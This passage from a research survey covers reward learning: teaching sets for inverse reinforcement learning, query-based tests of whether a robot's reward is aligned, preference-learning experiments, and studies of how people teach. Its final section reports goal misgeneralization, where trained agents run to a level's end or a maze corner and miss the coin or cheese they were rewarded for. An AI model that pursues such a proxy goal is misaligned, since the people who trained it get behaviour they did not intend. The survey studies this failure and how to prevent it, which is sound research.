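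For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. If the agent is indifferent at a probability of 0.6, the state's reward lies 60% of the way from worst to best. The learner can find the indifference point by binary search, for all states at once.

With 1,024 states and a precision of 0.001, the procedure takes 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 environments. The count is small because each answer is a complete policy, with one choice per state. By the information bound, even an ideal learner would need about 10 environments, since each state's reward requires about 10 binary answers and each environment provides one per state.

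Experimenters can rarely build arbitrary environments. For a learner that must pick from a fixed set, Amin and Singh propose a greedy strategy, which chooses the environment that guarantees the largest cut in the volume of remaining reward functions. This strategy needs at most n ln(V/ε) environments to come within ε of what the best strategy guarantees with n environments, where V is the starting volume. Like other greedy guarantees, this one is relative to the available set.

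Experiments tested the idea on 10 by 10 mazes in which one location was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. A learner restricted to one maze had an error of more than 5 for at least one location, even with the best of 100 random mazes and the best setting of the learning method.

### Counting surprises instead of examples

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into a known part that belongs to the task and an unknown part that belongs to the person and stays the same in every task. For example, a car gets a known reward for parking, but the learner doesn't know that the driver also cares about not boxing in neighbouring cars. The learner tries to find the unknown part.

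If the learner can choose the tasks, it needs only about log₂(1/ε) of them for a precision of ε, however many states there are. A precision of 0.001 takes 10 tasks. In every state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state whose reward is zero. The learner adds a known task reward to each state, sees whether the person stays, and adjusts the task reward by binary search. The task rewards come in known units, so the learner doesn't have to find the best and worst states first.

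More often, the learner cannot choose its tasks. In this setting, Amin and colleagues let it propose a policy for each task. The person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, and each such shortfall counts as a mistake.

Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of weights that might be correct and plans each task as if the centre were the truth. After a mistake, the learner knows that the person's behaviour beats its own plan by more than ε under the true weights. Under the weights at the centre, the plan looked at least as good. Comparing the two gives an inequality that cuts the ellipsoid through its centre and keeps the true weights. The learner then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half, which has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old volume, where d is the number of unknown weights. No cut removes any weights within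 ε/2 of the true ones, so the volume cannot shrink forever. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

For 10 weights and ε = 0.01, this allows about 1,570 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary who picks the tasks can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). Their proof gives about 33 mistakes in this case, so the true worst case could be much lower than 1,570.

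The bound holds over any number of tasks, even infinitely many, but it doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. An assistant that books restaurants for Alice can go years without a mistake and then make its first when the pandemic arrives. It would have learned nothing about her other preferences in the meantime, because tasks it already handles well produce no demonstrations.

The bound also depends on the person noticing the mistakes. Amin and colleagues say that a suboptimal policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't realize it is suboptimal. This is reasonable for matters of taste, but not for the program that judges code, because its errors may be too subtle for the engineer to see.

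A single demonstration from the beginning of the task may never reach the state where the agent went wrong, so Amin and colleagues have the person take over at that state instead. Because single demonstrations are noisy, the bound on mistakes then grows in proportion to d²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

### Testing a finished system

A tester can use the same inequalities to check whether a robot has the intended reward function. Brown and colleagues call a robot exactly aligned in an environment if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function. They assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it maximizes some reward function, and that this function is linear in features the human knows.

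It is not enough for the robot's weights to lie in the behavioural equivalence class of the human's policy. In the six-cell grid, *w* = 0 and *g* = −1 belong to the class, but a robot with these weights has no reason to leave, since white cells cost it nothing. The human's policy is only one of its optimal policies. Brown and colleagues therefore use strict inequalities:

θ′·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0,

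where θ′ is the robot's weights, a is any action that is optimal for the human in state s, and b is any action that is not. The feature totals μ come from the human's optimal policy. If all the inequalities hold, that policy is optimal for the robot too, and every action that the human would reject is strictly worse for the robot. The robot will then never take such an action. In the grid, the test is *w* < 0 and *g* < 2.539*w*. The weights (−1, −3) pass, while (−1, −2), (0, −1) and (0, 0) fail.

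The number of queries the test takes depends on what the tester can ask. In the table, k is the number of features and m is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.

| The robot reports | Queries | With 8 features and m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| its weights | 1 | 1 |
| the reward of a state | at most k | 8 |
| the value of a state or action | at most k(m + 1) | 16 |
| which of two courses of action it prefers | logarithmic in the precision required | varies |
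| an action, with no assumption of rationality | no finite number | none is enough |

Each answer to a reward query is a linear equation in the weights, so k independent answers determine them. The answer to a value query is the total future reward from a state, or from taking an action there. Subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state gives the reward of the current one. Each preference gives an inequality in the weights directly, and random preferences shrink the set of weights consistent with the answers exponentially fast.

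Actions are the weakest evidence. If a robot picks at random among four actions, only one of which is right, it passes n questions about a state with probability (1/4)^n. This is never zero, so no finite number of questions is certain to rule the robot out. A finite check would be enough if the tester could see the probability of each action in every state.

Assuming that the robot is rational helps, but a correct action can still come from the wrong reward function. In the six-cell grid, a robot that is rewarded for white cells (*w* = 1, *g* = −1) gains nothing by heading for the exit. From the top right cell, moving down and bumping into the wall are equally good. The robot may answer "down", as the human would, and then move among the white cells forever.

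Brown and colleagues tried both kinds of test on simulated grids. In one grid, a robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. Two preference questions are enough to verify any rational robot there, one asking whether it would rather reach the goal than cross more land, and the other whether it would rather cross land than water. Across random grids with 50 misaligned robots each, tests that used weights or preferences never passed a misaligned robot. Asking what the robot would do in states picked by the set-cover algorithm was almost as accurate but took more queries. Asking only in the states that produce the non-redundant inequalities took fewer queries, but more misaligned robots passed.

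### Two environments for every environment

Brown and colleagues also designed a test that covers infinitely many environments. They rescale the human's rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In each test environment, the robot can stay in its current state or gamble between the best and worst states, as in Amin and Singh's procedure. For a state worth 0.6 and a tolerance of 0.005, the gamble leads to the best state with probability 0.595 in the first environment and 0.605 in the second. The robot passes if it stays in every state in the first environment and gambles in every state in the second.

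A robot that rejects the poorer gamble and accepts the better one must value the state at between 0.595 and 0.605 on its own scale. Its answers also imply that it agrees with the human about which states are best and worst. The robot's and the human's reward functions therefore differ by at most 0.005 in any state. In general, if they differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2, the total discounted reward of any policy differs by at most ε/2 between them. The robot's policy is at least as good as the human's by the robot's rewards, so it can be worse by at most ε by the human's rewards. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, ε(1 − γ)/2 is 0.005.

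The count of two is a little misleading because each query requires a complete policy. With 1,000 states, the robot has to make 998 choices in each environment. The test still checks every state, as expected from the counts for family D, but it uses only two environments to do so. The number of environments needed to find an unknown reward function this way grows with log d and log(1/ε).

The assumptions are strong. The tester has to know the human's reward for every state and be able to build any environment from those states, including one where the robot can be sent from any state to the best one. The robot has to pursue the same reward function in the test as elsewhere. The proof also divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards, so it doesn't cover a robot that is indifferent to everything, even though such a robot could pass the test.

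### A test for simulated drivers

People usually can't write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from preferences. In a driving simulator, a program repeatedly shows a person two trajectories of a car and asks which is better. It then drops questions in which the two are nearly equal and questions whose answers follow from the others. A robot passes if it answers the remaining questions as the person did.

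With a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them used only 6 of the 100 questions the human had answered. Once the human had answered 50 questions, further answers hardly improved accuracy. The correct classifications came from a longer test of over 1,000 questions of the same kind, so the result shows that a short test can replace a long one, but it doesn't measure how the robots would drive.

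In a pilot with real human preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers used their own preferences and counted a robot as aligned if one trajectory that was optimal for it looked reasonable to them. They describe this procedure as unjustified because the robot might misbehave in situations that the trajectory doesn't reach. Many of the questions also compared two bad trajectories, which is a weakness because a robot can rank bad options differently from the human and still always choose the best one.

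### When the learner sees different features

All these results assume that the teacher and the learner describe situations with the same features. Suppose the learner in the six-cell grid cannot see colour and has only one weight for all cells. After a demonstration from the top right, the long route implies that the weight is at least 0, and the refusal to bump into the wall implies that it is at most 0. Only 0 fits, which would mean that the teacher doesn't care about anything. Someone who looked at this result would at least have reason to suspect a problem. A demonstration from the bottom row gives no such sign. The learner concludes that it should leave as quickly as possible, and it will cross the grey cell.

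Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, show that the optimal policy can be the wrong one to demonstrate to a learner with a limited view of the environment. In their example, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, up to a common scale, and the learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. It copies the teacher by matching the discounted time the teacher spends in that cell. The optimal policy goes right and then alternates between the last two cells, for an average reward of 0.75 per step. But a policy that goes left and alternates between the first two cells looks the same to the learner, and it earns an average of −0.75.

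The teacher can improve the learner's worst-case result by demonstrating an inferior policy. If she goes to the middle and alternates between it and the cell to its right, she earns 0.25 per step. The only other simple policy that looks the same to the learner alternates between the middle and the cell to its left, which earns −0.25 per step.

Haug and colleagues measure the problem by the teaching risk, which is the length of the part of the weight vector the learner cannot see, after scaling the whole vector to length 1. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly in the features it sees, its loss is at most the teaching risk times the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. In the five-cell example, the risk is 1, the highest possible value. If the learner also recognizes the last cell, the risk falls to 0.77, and if it recognizes the first cell as well, to 0.45.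 Adding one feature that measured how good each cell is would bring the risk to 0.

The teaching risk depends only on which features the learner can observe, so more demonstrations don't change it. Haug and colleagues therefore let the teacher give the learner new features, each time choosing the one that reduces the risk most. The teacher has to know which features the learner lacks, which is hard to determine for a trained network.

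### When the environment changes

A learner can also draw the wrong conclusion from a demonstration if it plans differently from the teacher. Suppose the real weights in the six-cell grid are *w* = −1 and *g* = −2. A teacher with γ = 0.9 takes the short route through the grey cell. A learner that uses γ = 0.5 would take that route only if the grey cell's penalty were at most 1.375 times a white cell's, so it infers that the ratio is within that limit. The true ratio is 2, so the learner rules out the true reward function even though the demonstration was perfect.

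Even with identical planning, one environment may not be enough to identify the reward function. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that unlimited feedback in one environment leaves the reward function ambiguous if another environment allows comparisons along a new direction. For example, every option Alice had before the pandemic involved a restaurant, so the weight on restaurants cancelled out of every comparison. The general proof likewise takes a direction that never affects a comparison in the first environment but does affect one in the second. Adding any multiple of it to the true weights changes nothing in the first environment, and a large enough multiple reverses a preference in the second.

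Richer data from the same environment don't remove this ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers experts whose choices are partly random, so how often they make each choice also shows how strong their preferences are.

The proof in that 2026 paper shows that, for fixed starting conditions and dynamics, two ambiguities remain. Rewards in states that the expert never reaches can be anything. The learner also cannot detect potential shaping, which adds a bonus for being in a state and subtracts the expected bonus for the next state. Over a full course of action the bonuses cancel, leaving only a constant that depends on the starting state. But the amount subtracted depends on the probability of each next state, so shaping that cancels in training may stop cancelling when the dynamics change.

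Larian and colleagues also found that, with five queries in a small grid, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights more than other kinds of feedback, because each one provides a comparison between the chosen action and every alternative in every state it visits. With unlimited queries, comparisons between pairs of trajectories narrowed the weights more than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. A demonstration never shows which of two bad trajectories is worse. That information doesn't help an agent act well in the same environment, but it can matter in another where the best options are gone.

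Their teaching algorithm applies greedy set cover twice, first to pick environments that together supply every available inequality, and then to pick the feedback to give in each. They generated 50 grid layouts with the same reward function and held out 10. In the simpler of two domains, learners taught this way lost no reward on the held-out layouts, whichever kind of feedback they received. In the other, which has lava to avoid, they lost almost none. Learners that received the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen layouts did worse in both domains. With demonstrations, the algorithm used an average of 4.3 layouts in the simpler domain and 5.5 in the lava domain.

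In these experiments, the teacher knew the true reward function and made no errors, and the same generator produced the teaching and held-out layouts. If a generator put a restaurant in every layout, teaching would leave the weight on restaurants undetermined, and tests on the held-out layouts would not reveal this.

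## Simulations and studies of people teaching objectives

People sometimes pick the option they like less, unlike the teacher in Larian and colleagues' experiments. To measure how many questions it takes to learn what people want, researchers mostly simulate people who make such mistakes and occasionally recruit volunteers.

### How a learner chooses its comparisons

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a design that most of this research shares. The learner shows a person two courses of action and asks which is better. Each course of action ξ has a list of feature totals φ(ξ), such as the distance a delivery robot covers on grass and on gravel. Its reward is w·φ(ξ), where w is the list of weights the learner is trying to find. The person chooses option A over option B with probability

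P(A) = exp(w·φ(A)) / (exp(w·φ(A)) + exp(w·φ(B))).

The person picks A 88% of the time if its reward is 2 points higher than the other option's, and 55% of the time if it is 0.2 points higher. The learner keeps a probability for every candidate set of weights, and each answer raises the probability of the candidates that predicted it.

To pick the next question, the learner estimates how much each possible pair would reduce its uncertainty about w. Suppose two candidate values of w are equally likely, and for some pair one predicts A with 95% probability and the other predicts B with 95% probability. The answer then gives about 0.71 bits of information, compared with 1 bit if both predictions were certain. If both candidates give A and B equal probability, the answer gives no information, even though the learner can't predict it.

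The method goes back to 2017, when Sadigh and colleagues had a learner generate pairs of trajectories and ask about the pair expected to remove the most volume from the set of possible weights. Volume is a poor guide when answers are noisy. Two identical options would score well because either reply halves the probability of every candidate, but the candidates' relative probabilities would stay the same. Later researchers switched to information gain, which also produces questions that are easier to answer, according to *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025).

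### Query counts in theory and in simulation

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) describe how many questions a learner would need if people never made mistakes. Each answer rules out part of the region of weights that fit the answers so far, and the learner builds its next pair of options so that the cut passes through a central point of what remains. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of weights, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error allowed. For eight weights, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is about 77 questions before constant factors. Reducing the allowed error tenfold adds about 27 more.

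Shi and Knox report only theoretical results. Their method cannot recover from a wrong answer, which permanently removes the true weights from the region.

Tung and colleagues tested a learner that designs both the environment and the question. It draws varied candidate objectives from its current beliefs, plans the best route for each, and finds the most informative pair of routes. It repeats this in altered environments, for instance with gravel in place of grass, and asks about the most informative pair overall. With 10 simulated users, this learner converged within 15 questions, while the best older method took about 25.

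On new grid maps, the full method lost 0.7% of the achievable reward, but either half of it alone did no better than the older method, which uses random routes and lost 4.4%. Varied candidates in a fixed environment lost 4.5%, and altered environments with routes based on a single average guess lost 4.8%. Varied candidates would help little on a fixed map if they often share the same best route, as the two goals of Alice's assistant shared the same bookings.

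A robot often has some demonstrations before it asks anything, and these can mislead it. Merker and colleagues simulated a person who demonstrates how to carry a mug of coffee but ignores, for example, its distance from people. The ordinary method starts from the resulting beliefs and uses its first questions to correct them. Their method first uses the variation in the demonstrations to identify which features the person conveyed poorly, and uses a language model to mark the irrelevant ones. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its beliefs about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero, so the most informative questions are then about the poorly taught features.

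The researchers ran 20 configurations of two simulated tasks. Each task had eight features, four of them relevant, and one or two of the relevant features were poorly taught. They scored each learner by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest. The new method beat the ordinary one by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. But when the new method mistook a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one, it discarded good information and started out behind the ordinary one.

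These counts are small compared with those of Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They simulated people using assistive devices such as exoskeletons. A user tries a control setting, the system measures eight outcomes, and the user says whether this setting was better than the previous one. The system has to learn both which outcomes each setting produces and the reward, which is a nonlinear function of those outcomes.

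Park and Collins counted the questions needed before the learner mispredicted only 10% of preferences on a held-out test. Choosing settings at random took 958 questions, choosing them by information gain took 563, and their strategy took 413. Their strategy looks one step ahead and picks the setting that should most reduce uncertainty about a group of comparisons near the user's point of indifference. At two minutes a question, 413 questions would take a person almost 14 hours.

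### Why the counts exceed the logarithmic ideal

For a rough idea of the minimum number of answers needed, suppose the reward is linear with eight weights and the differences between options point equally often in every direction. Two sets of weights then disagree on a share of pairs equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, so an error of 10% allows an angle of 18 degrees. Covering every possibility to within 18 degrees takes at least about 25,000 sets of weights, and 15 error-free answers can single out one of 25,000. Park and Collins's best strategy used more than 27 times as many answers.

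Part of the difference is that their reward is not linear, so the learner has to estimate more than eight numbers. In their simulations, a learner that assumed a linear reward never got its error down to 10%, and more questions would not have helped.

Noise becomes a bigger problem as learning succeeds, because similar sets of weights disagree only about pairs to which both give nearly equal rewards, and people make the most mistakes on those pairs. The table below gives the chance of a wrong answer for different gaps in reward between the two options in Park and Collins's simulation, where rewards range from 0 to 1. The last column gives the most that one answer can reveal.

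| Reward gap | Chance of a wrong answer | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | almost 0% | 1.00 bits |
| 0.08 | 0.23% | 0.98 bits |
| 0.04 | 7.9% | 0.60 bits |
| 0.02 | 24.0% | 0.21 bits |
| 0.01 | 36.2% | 0.06 bits |

When the gap is small, halving it cuts the information from each answer to about a quarter, so each further step in precision takes about four times as many answers as the one before. If the answers had no errors, every step would take the same number.

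Clear preferences therefore take few questions to learn. When the test contained only pairs with a gap of at least 0.08, the learner reached 10% error after about 50 questions. It used most of the other 360 or so to distinguish near-ties. Distinguishing near-ties matters little if the learner only has to choose well among options like those in the test, but it matters more if the learned reward has to work under new constraints. When Park and Collins restricted four of the eight control parameters in 210 different ways, their strategy lost the least reward. Without restrictions, it did about as well as information gain.

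Information gain can also need more questions than random choice, as it did in the simulation with the most outcomes. Park and Collins think it favored questions in regions where the learner had hardly any data and its candidates disagreed only because each extrapolated differently. Answers there reveal little about the rest of the space. The guarantee for greedy questioning does not rule this out, because it assumes the learner knows exactly which candidates remain.

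Missing features are the only cause of error that extra questions cannot offset. The learner's error rose sharply when it lacked outcomes that the simulated user cared about, but irrelevant outcomes did only modest harm. Park and Collins conclude that experimenters should keep any feature that is moderately likely to matter.

The set of available options can have a similar effect. Merker and colleagues tested their learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a stand-in for a cat. When the demonstrations ignored the cat, the ordinary method still brought the knife too close to it after ten questions. Few of the available trajectories avoided both the cat and the stove, so comparisons that would have taught the robot to balance the two were rare.

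### Volunteers answering a robot's questions

Merker and colleagues also recruited 12 people to answer questions about the coffee task. They varied whether the robot started from the corrected beliefs, and whether it told participants which feature it was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. After ten questions, each change alone had improved the learned reward by about the same amount, and the two together had improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

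In the simulations, when only one feature was poorly taught, explanations helped at first, but then the learned reward got worse because the teaching focused on that feature alone. Someone who attends only to the distance to the laptop shows that distance matters, but not how to weigh it against keeping the mug upright. One participant in the study was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others. Participants rated the workload lower with explanations, at about 17 out of 100 compared with 25, but their rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference.

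Answering questions is physically much easier than guiding a robot arm by hand, which a separate group of 12 had done in an earlier study. With physical effort excluded, the two groups' workloads did not differ significantly. This only partly supports the common assumption that comparisons are easy for people.

These designs also require people to pick one option. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, object that a person may find two options incomparable, for example when one drive is faster and the other safer. Refusing to choose shows where the person's objectives conflict, but such answers are usually discarded or modeled as indifference. To allow for incomparable options, a learner has to give each option several scores. Drago and colleagues prove that fitting such a model to the answers is a harder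 kind of optimization problem, in which a search can get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

### Whether people choose the examples that theory prescribes

A teacher can convey a cutoff on a single scale with only two examples, one just on either side of it. Khan, Mutlu and Zhu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, watched people teach such a cutoff to a robot. They found three strategies, one of which was to start with easy examples far from the cutoff and work inwards. According to the lecture slides *A Computational Teaching Theory*, none of the teachers started at the cutoff.

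Teaching with extreme examples can make sense when the learner does not know which feature matters. Suppose there are ten features, each ranging from 0 to 1, and the true rule is a cutoff at 0.5 on the first. The teacher shows two examples that vary at random in the other nine features. If the examples fall just on either side of 0.5, almost no cutoff on the first feature separates them, but they differ by a third on average on each of the other features. A learner that picks at random among the cutoffs that fit will nearly always pick the wrong feature. If the examples are at 0 and 1 instead, it will pick the right feature about a quarter of the time. Two examples near the cutoff are enough to locate it only when the learner already knows which feature matters.

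People change their behaviour to make an objective clear. In *Showing versus Doing*, a paper that dates from 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked 60 online participants to walk to one of three possible goals on a grid. Half only had to reach the goal, and half had to show a partner where it was. If the goal is up and to the right while another possible goal lies straight to the right, going up first makes the intention clear sooner. Participants who were showing the goal took the clearer route in 61% of the relevant trials, compared with 35% for the others. The showing group did this even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

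In a second experiment, the grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or penalized, giving eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe. People who only wanted to finish took an efficient route, which might avoid the coloured tiles entirely and reveal nothing about them. People who were showing which colours were safe made detours across every safe colour, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and walked back and forth between two safe colours. A standard learning algorithm that assumed nobody was teaching recovered the rewards more accurately from these paths than from the efficient ones.

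Novices can learn to teach better. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) had 20 novices teach a robot arm to reach a point by rating eight of its movements. The learner had eight unknown numbers, so it needed at least eight ratings, which left no extra ratings to average out mistakes. Ten participants practised with the ideal rating displayed next to their own. Afterwards, their ratings were 83% closer to the ideal, and the robot's paths deviated 89% less from the correct ones. The ten who practised without this guidance did not improve significantly.

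The trained group's ratings also had 64% less error on a task they had not practised, reaching a line. The robot's paths deviated 70% less, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), perhaps because several policies earn the same reward on that task. Participants rated movements that a program had picked at random, so the study measures the quality of their labels and does not test whether people can choose a teaching set.

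### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

A learner that draws conclusions from what a person leaves out can go wrong if the person is not teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and has to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who is just walking uses it half the time, while someone who is teaching always uses it.

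Suppose a robot starts with even odds on whether grass is allowed, then sees the person walk on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is just walking, concludes there is a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, concludes the chance is zero. If the person was just walking, the pedagogic robot has ruled out a possibility that may be true.

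Milli and Dragan prove that this error is never the cheaper one. Let U be the payoff that the person and the robot share, such as the accuracy of the robot's conclusion. Then

U(teaching, pedagogic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, pedagogic),

where the first entry describes the person and the second the robot. The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best possible response to a person who teaches. The second holds because a person who teaches adapts her behaviour to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as before. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a person who is not teaching. So if a designer has to guess wrong, it is better to miss a lesson than to imagine one.

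They then tested both robots on the paths from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did at least as well as the pedagogic one with people who were teaching, which the proof does not predict. The difference was not significant, but the pedagogic robot should have had the advantage, and cognitive scientists had fitted its model of people to this kind of data.

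Milli and Dragan suspect the cause is variation between people, since some participants in the teaching group taught much less deliberately than others. Letting the robot estimate how deliberately each person was teaching made no difference. They also found that a model that predicts people's actions better can make the robot's conclusions worse. Most steps on a path look the same under all eight reward functions, so a model can be more accurate on those steps but less accurate on the few that distinguish the reward functions.

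Teachers can misjudge learners too. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023) describes earlier work on teaching an average, where one example is enough if the teacher knows how the learner works. If the learner starts with a guess of 0 that counts as one example, a teacher who knows this can show 20 to teach the value 10. A teacher who thinks the learner simply averages its examples shows 10, and the learner moves to 5, then 6.7, then 7.5, taking 99 examples to reach 9.9. In Zayanov and colleagues' method, the teacher asks the learner in every round to act from a chosen starting point, infers what it currently believes, and picks the next demonstration accordingly. They tested this in simulated driving with a learner that acted on its current reward function.

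### Objectives that the experimenter already knows

An experimenter needs the right answers to say that a learner reached 10% error. Tung and colleagues generated them with a program, as did Park and Collins. Merker and colleagues told their volunteers the four things to care about, and Ho and colleagues told theirs which tiles were safe. These studies therefore measure how quickly a learner can pick up an objective that a person or program already has. Alice has no list of the features she cares about, so her assistant must first find out which ones belong on it.

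With three colours or eight named features, the experimenter also knows that the learner's class of candidate objectives includes the true one. Park and Collins relaxed this by testing their learner on users from three other mathematical families, and its error after 1,000 questions stayed between 6.4% and 7.7%. However, none of these families was built to include isolated exceptions. Park and Collins justify their smooth functions by assuming that people's preferences have no "discrete contextual switches or hidden thresholds". The pandemic was a contextual switch for Alice, and every faulty copy in family D has a switch in one situation. A learner with such a fault can score almost perfectly on a random test.

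Errors in real users' ratings would be harder to find and correct. Sun and colleagues calculate ideal ratings with a formula that penalizes large movements to protect the robot, so a movement that takes the arm straight to its target in one large step gets the lowest score. A novice who rates that movement highly is wrong by the formula, and training corrects her. Without the formula, an experimenter could not tell whether she had misunderstood the task or wanted something else.

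## Experiments with trained networks and language models

Researchers who simulate reward learning usually write the learner themselves, so they know how each answer changes its beliefs. A neural network is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a large set of numbers, called parameters, to improve the average score on the training examples. The network has no list of candidate goals to rule out, so only experiments can show whether a few well-chosen examples determine its goal.

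### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. On test levels with the coin in a random place, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

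If "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were the only candidate goals, one level with the coin away from the end would be a teaching set. Langosco and colleagues retrained agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. In a training run of 100,000 levels, 2% would be 2,000 levels, whereas the theory requires only one.

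The researchers counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that skipped the coin and reached the end, since only the latter show goal misgeneralization. An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it by accident, so they also measured how often this would happen with an invisible coin. Even agents that had never trained with a moved coin did a little better than this baseline.

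The researchers also trained an agent to control a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to run to the corner. They then trained new agents on mazes where the cheese was placed at random in a region around the corner, using wider and wider regions. Once the region is several cells wide, most levels contradict the goal "go to the corner", yet the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One rule that fits all these levels is "go to the corner and look for cheese nearby", and only cheese far from the corner rules it out. A teaching set chosen to distinguish the two goals the experimenters had in mind was too small, because the network could learn many goals between them.

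### How many distinguishing levels ordinary training needs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied smaller shares of distinguishing levels in three kinds of maze. In each kind, the reward follows the intended goal. Pursuing an unintended goal leads to similar behaviour in ordinary levels but different behaviour in distinguishing levels.

| Maze | Intended goal | Unintended goal | Distinguishing level | Share ordinary training needed |
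|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | cheese in a random place | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys as well as open chests | 10 keys and 3 chests instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | about 10% |

The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Ordinary training draws levels at random from a fixed mix. When the share was well below the figure in the table, agents learned to solve mazes but not which goal to pursue, so they did well on ordinary levels but scored highly by the unintended goal on distinguishing ones.

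The threshold is hard to predict. The researchers made the dish especially easy to notice by giving it six channels of the agent's input and the cheese only one, but the dish maze needed the smallest share. Training much longer in that maze made the agents only slightly more robust.

Agents also learned goals that were partly right. In one maze, the researchers put the cheese in 122 different places and recorded where a trained mouse could find it. Mice trained on a larger share of distinguishing levels found it in more of these places. An agent can therefore pass a test with the cheese in one unusual place and fail with it in another.

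### Why one example does so little

A version-space learner rules out a goal as soon as one example contradicts it, but ordinary training only optimizes average performance. Suppose each training batch contains 256 levels, and one level in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner. About 77% of batches then contain no such level. When one does appear, it has a weight of 1/256 in the average used to update the parameters. The update may move the parameters slightly towards "go to the cheese", but it does not rule out "go to the corner".

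Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the agent sees rewards only for what it does, whereas a labelled example includes the right answer. A mouse that runs to an empty corner gets no reward, which gives it a reason to do something else but does not show it where the reward was. Only the runs in which it reaches the cheese teach it that the cheese matters.

The order of training examples also affects what a network learns, whereas the version space after a set of examples is the same whatever their order. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one coloured shape, then trained copies of them to reach another. After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first target, even when the second target did not have them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about what was new in the second target. Reversing the order of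 two such targets could change the final preferences considerably.

Preferences found in one network also do not reliably hold in another. Brown and Young's agents ranked shape above colour, but a simulated mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained ranked colour above shape. It had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, and when offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A teacher who relied on either result to decide which examples to leave out could be wrong about the next network.

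### Picking levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to make better use of the few distinguishing levels by having a program select training levels where the policy has high regret, meaning it earns much less reward than the best possible policy would. In the corner maze, a mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret in ordinary levels and large regret in levels where the cheese has moved. The moved-cheese levels therefore displace the others in training until the mouse starts going to the cheese.

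In theory, minimizing worst-case regret solves the problem. The mouse sees the whole maze, so some policy is optimal, with zero regret, in every level. If training brings the worst-case regret within ε of zero, the resulting policy therefore loses at most ε on average under any mix of levels, including mixes that contain only distinguishing ones. Training for the highest average reward does not guarantee this.

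In practice, the program has to find high-regret levels and estimate their regret. The researchers tested two ways of finding them. One samples levels from the original mix and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. The other also makes random edits to the levels it has kept, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high. To estimate regret, the program subtracts the agent's current score in a level from its best score there so far. The researchers compared this with using the exact best possible score, which they could calculate only because the mazes are simple.

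In the corner maze, every regret-based method avoided the unintended goal when 1% of levels distinguished it from the intended one, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest method combined edited levels with exact regret and worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

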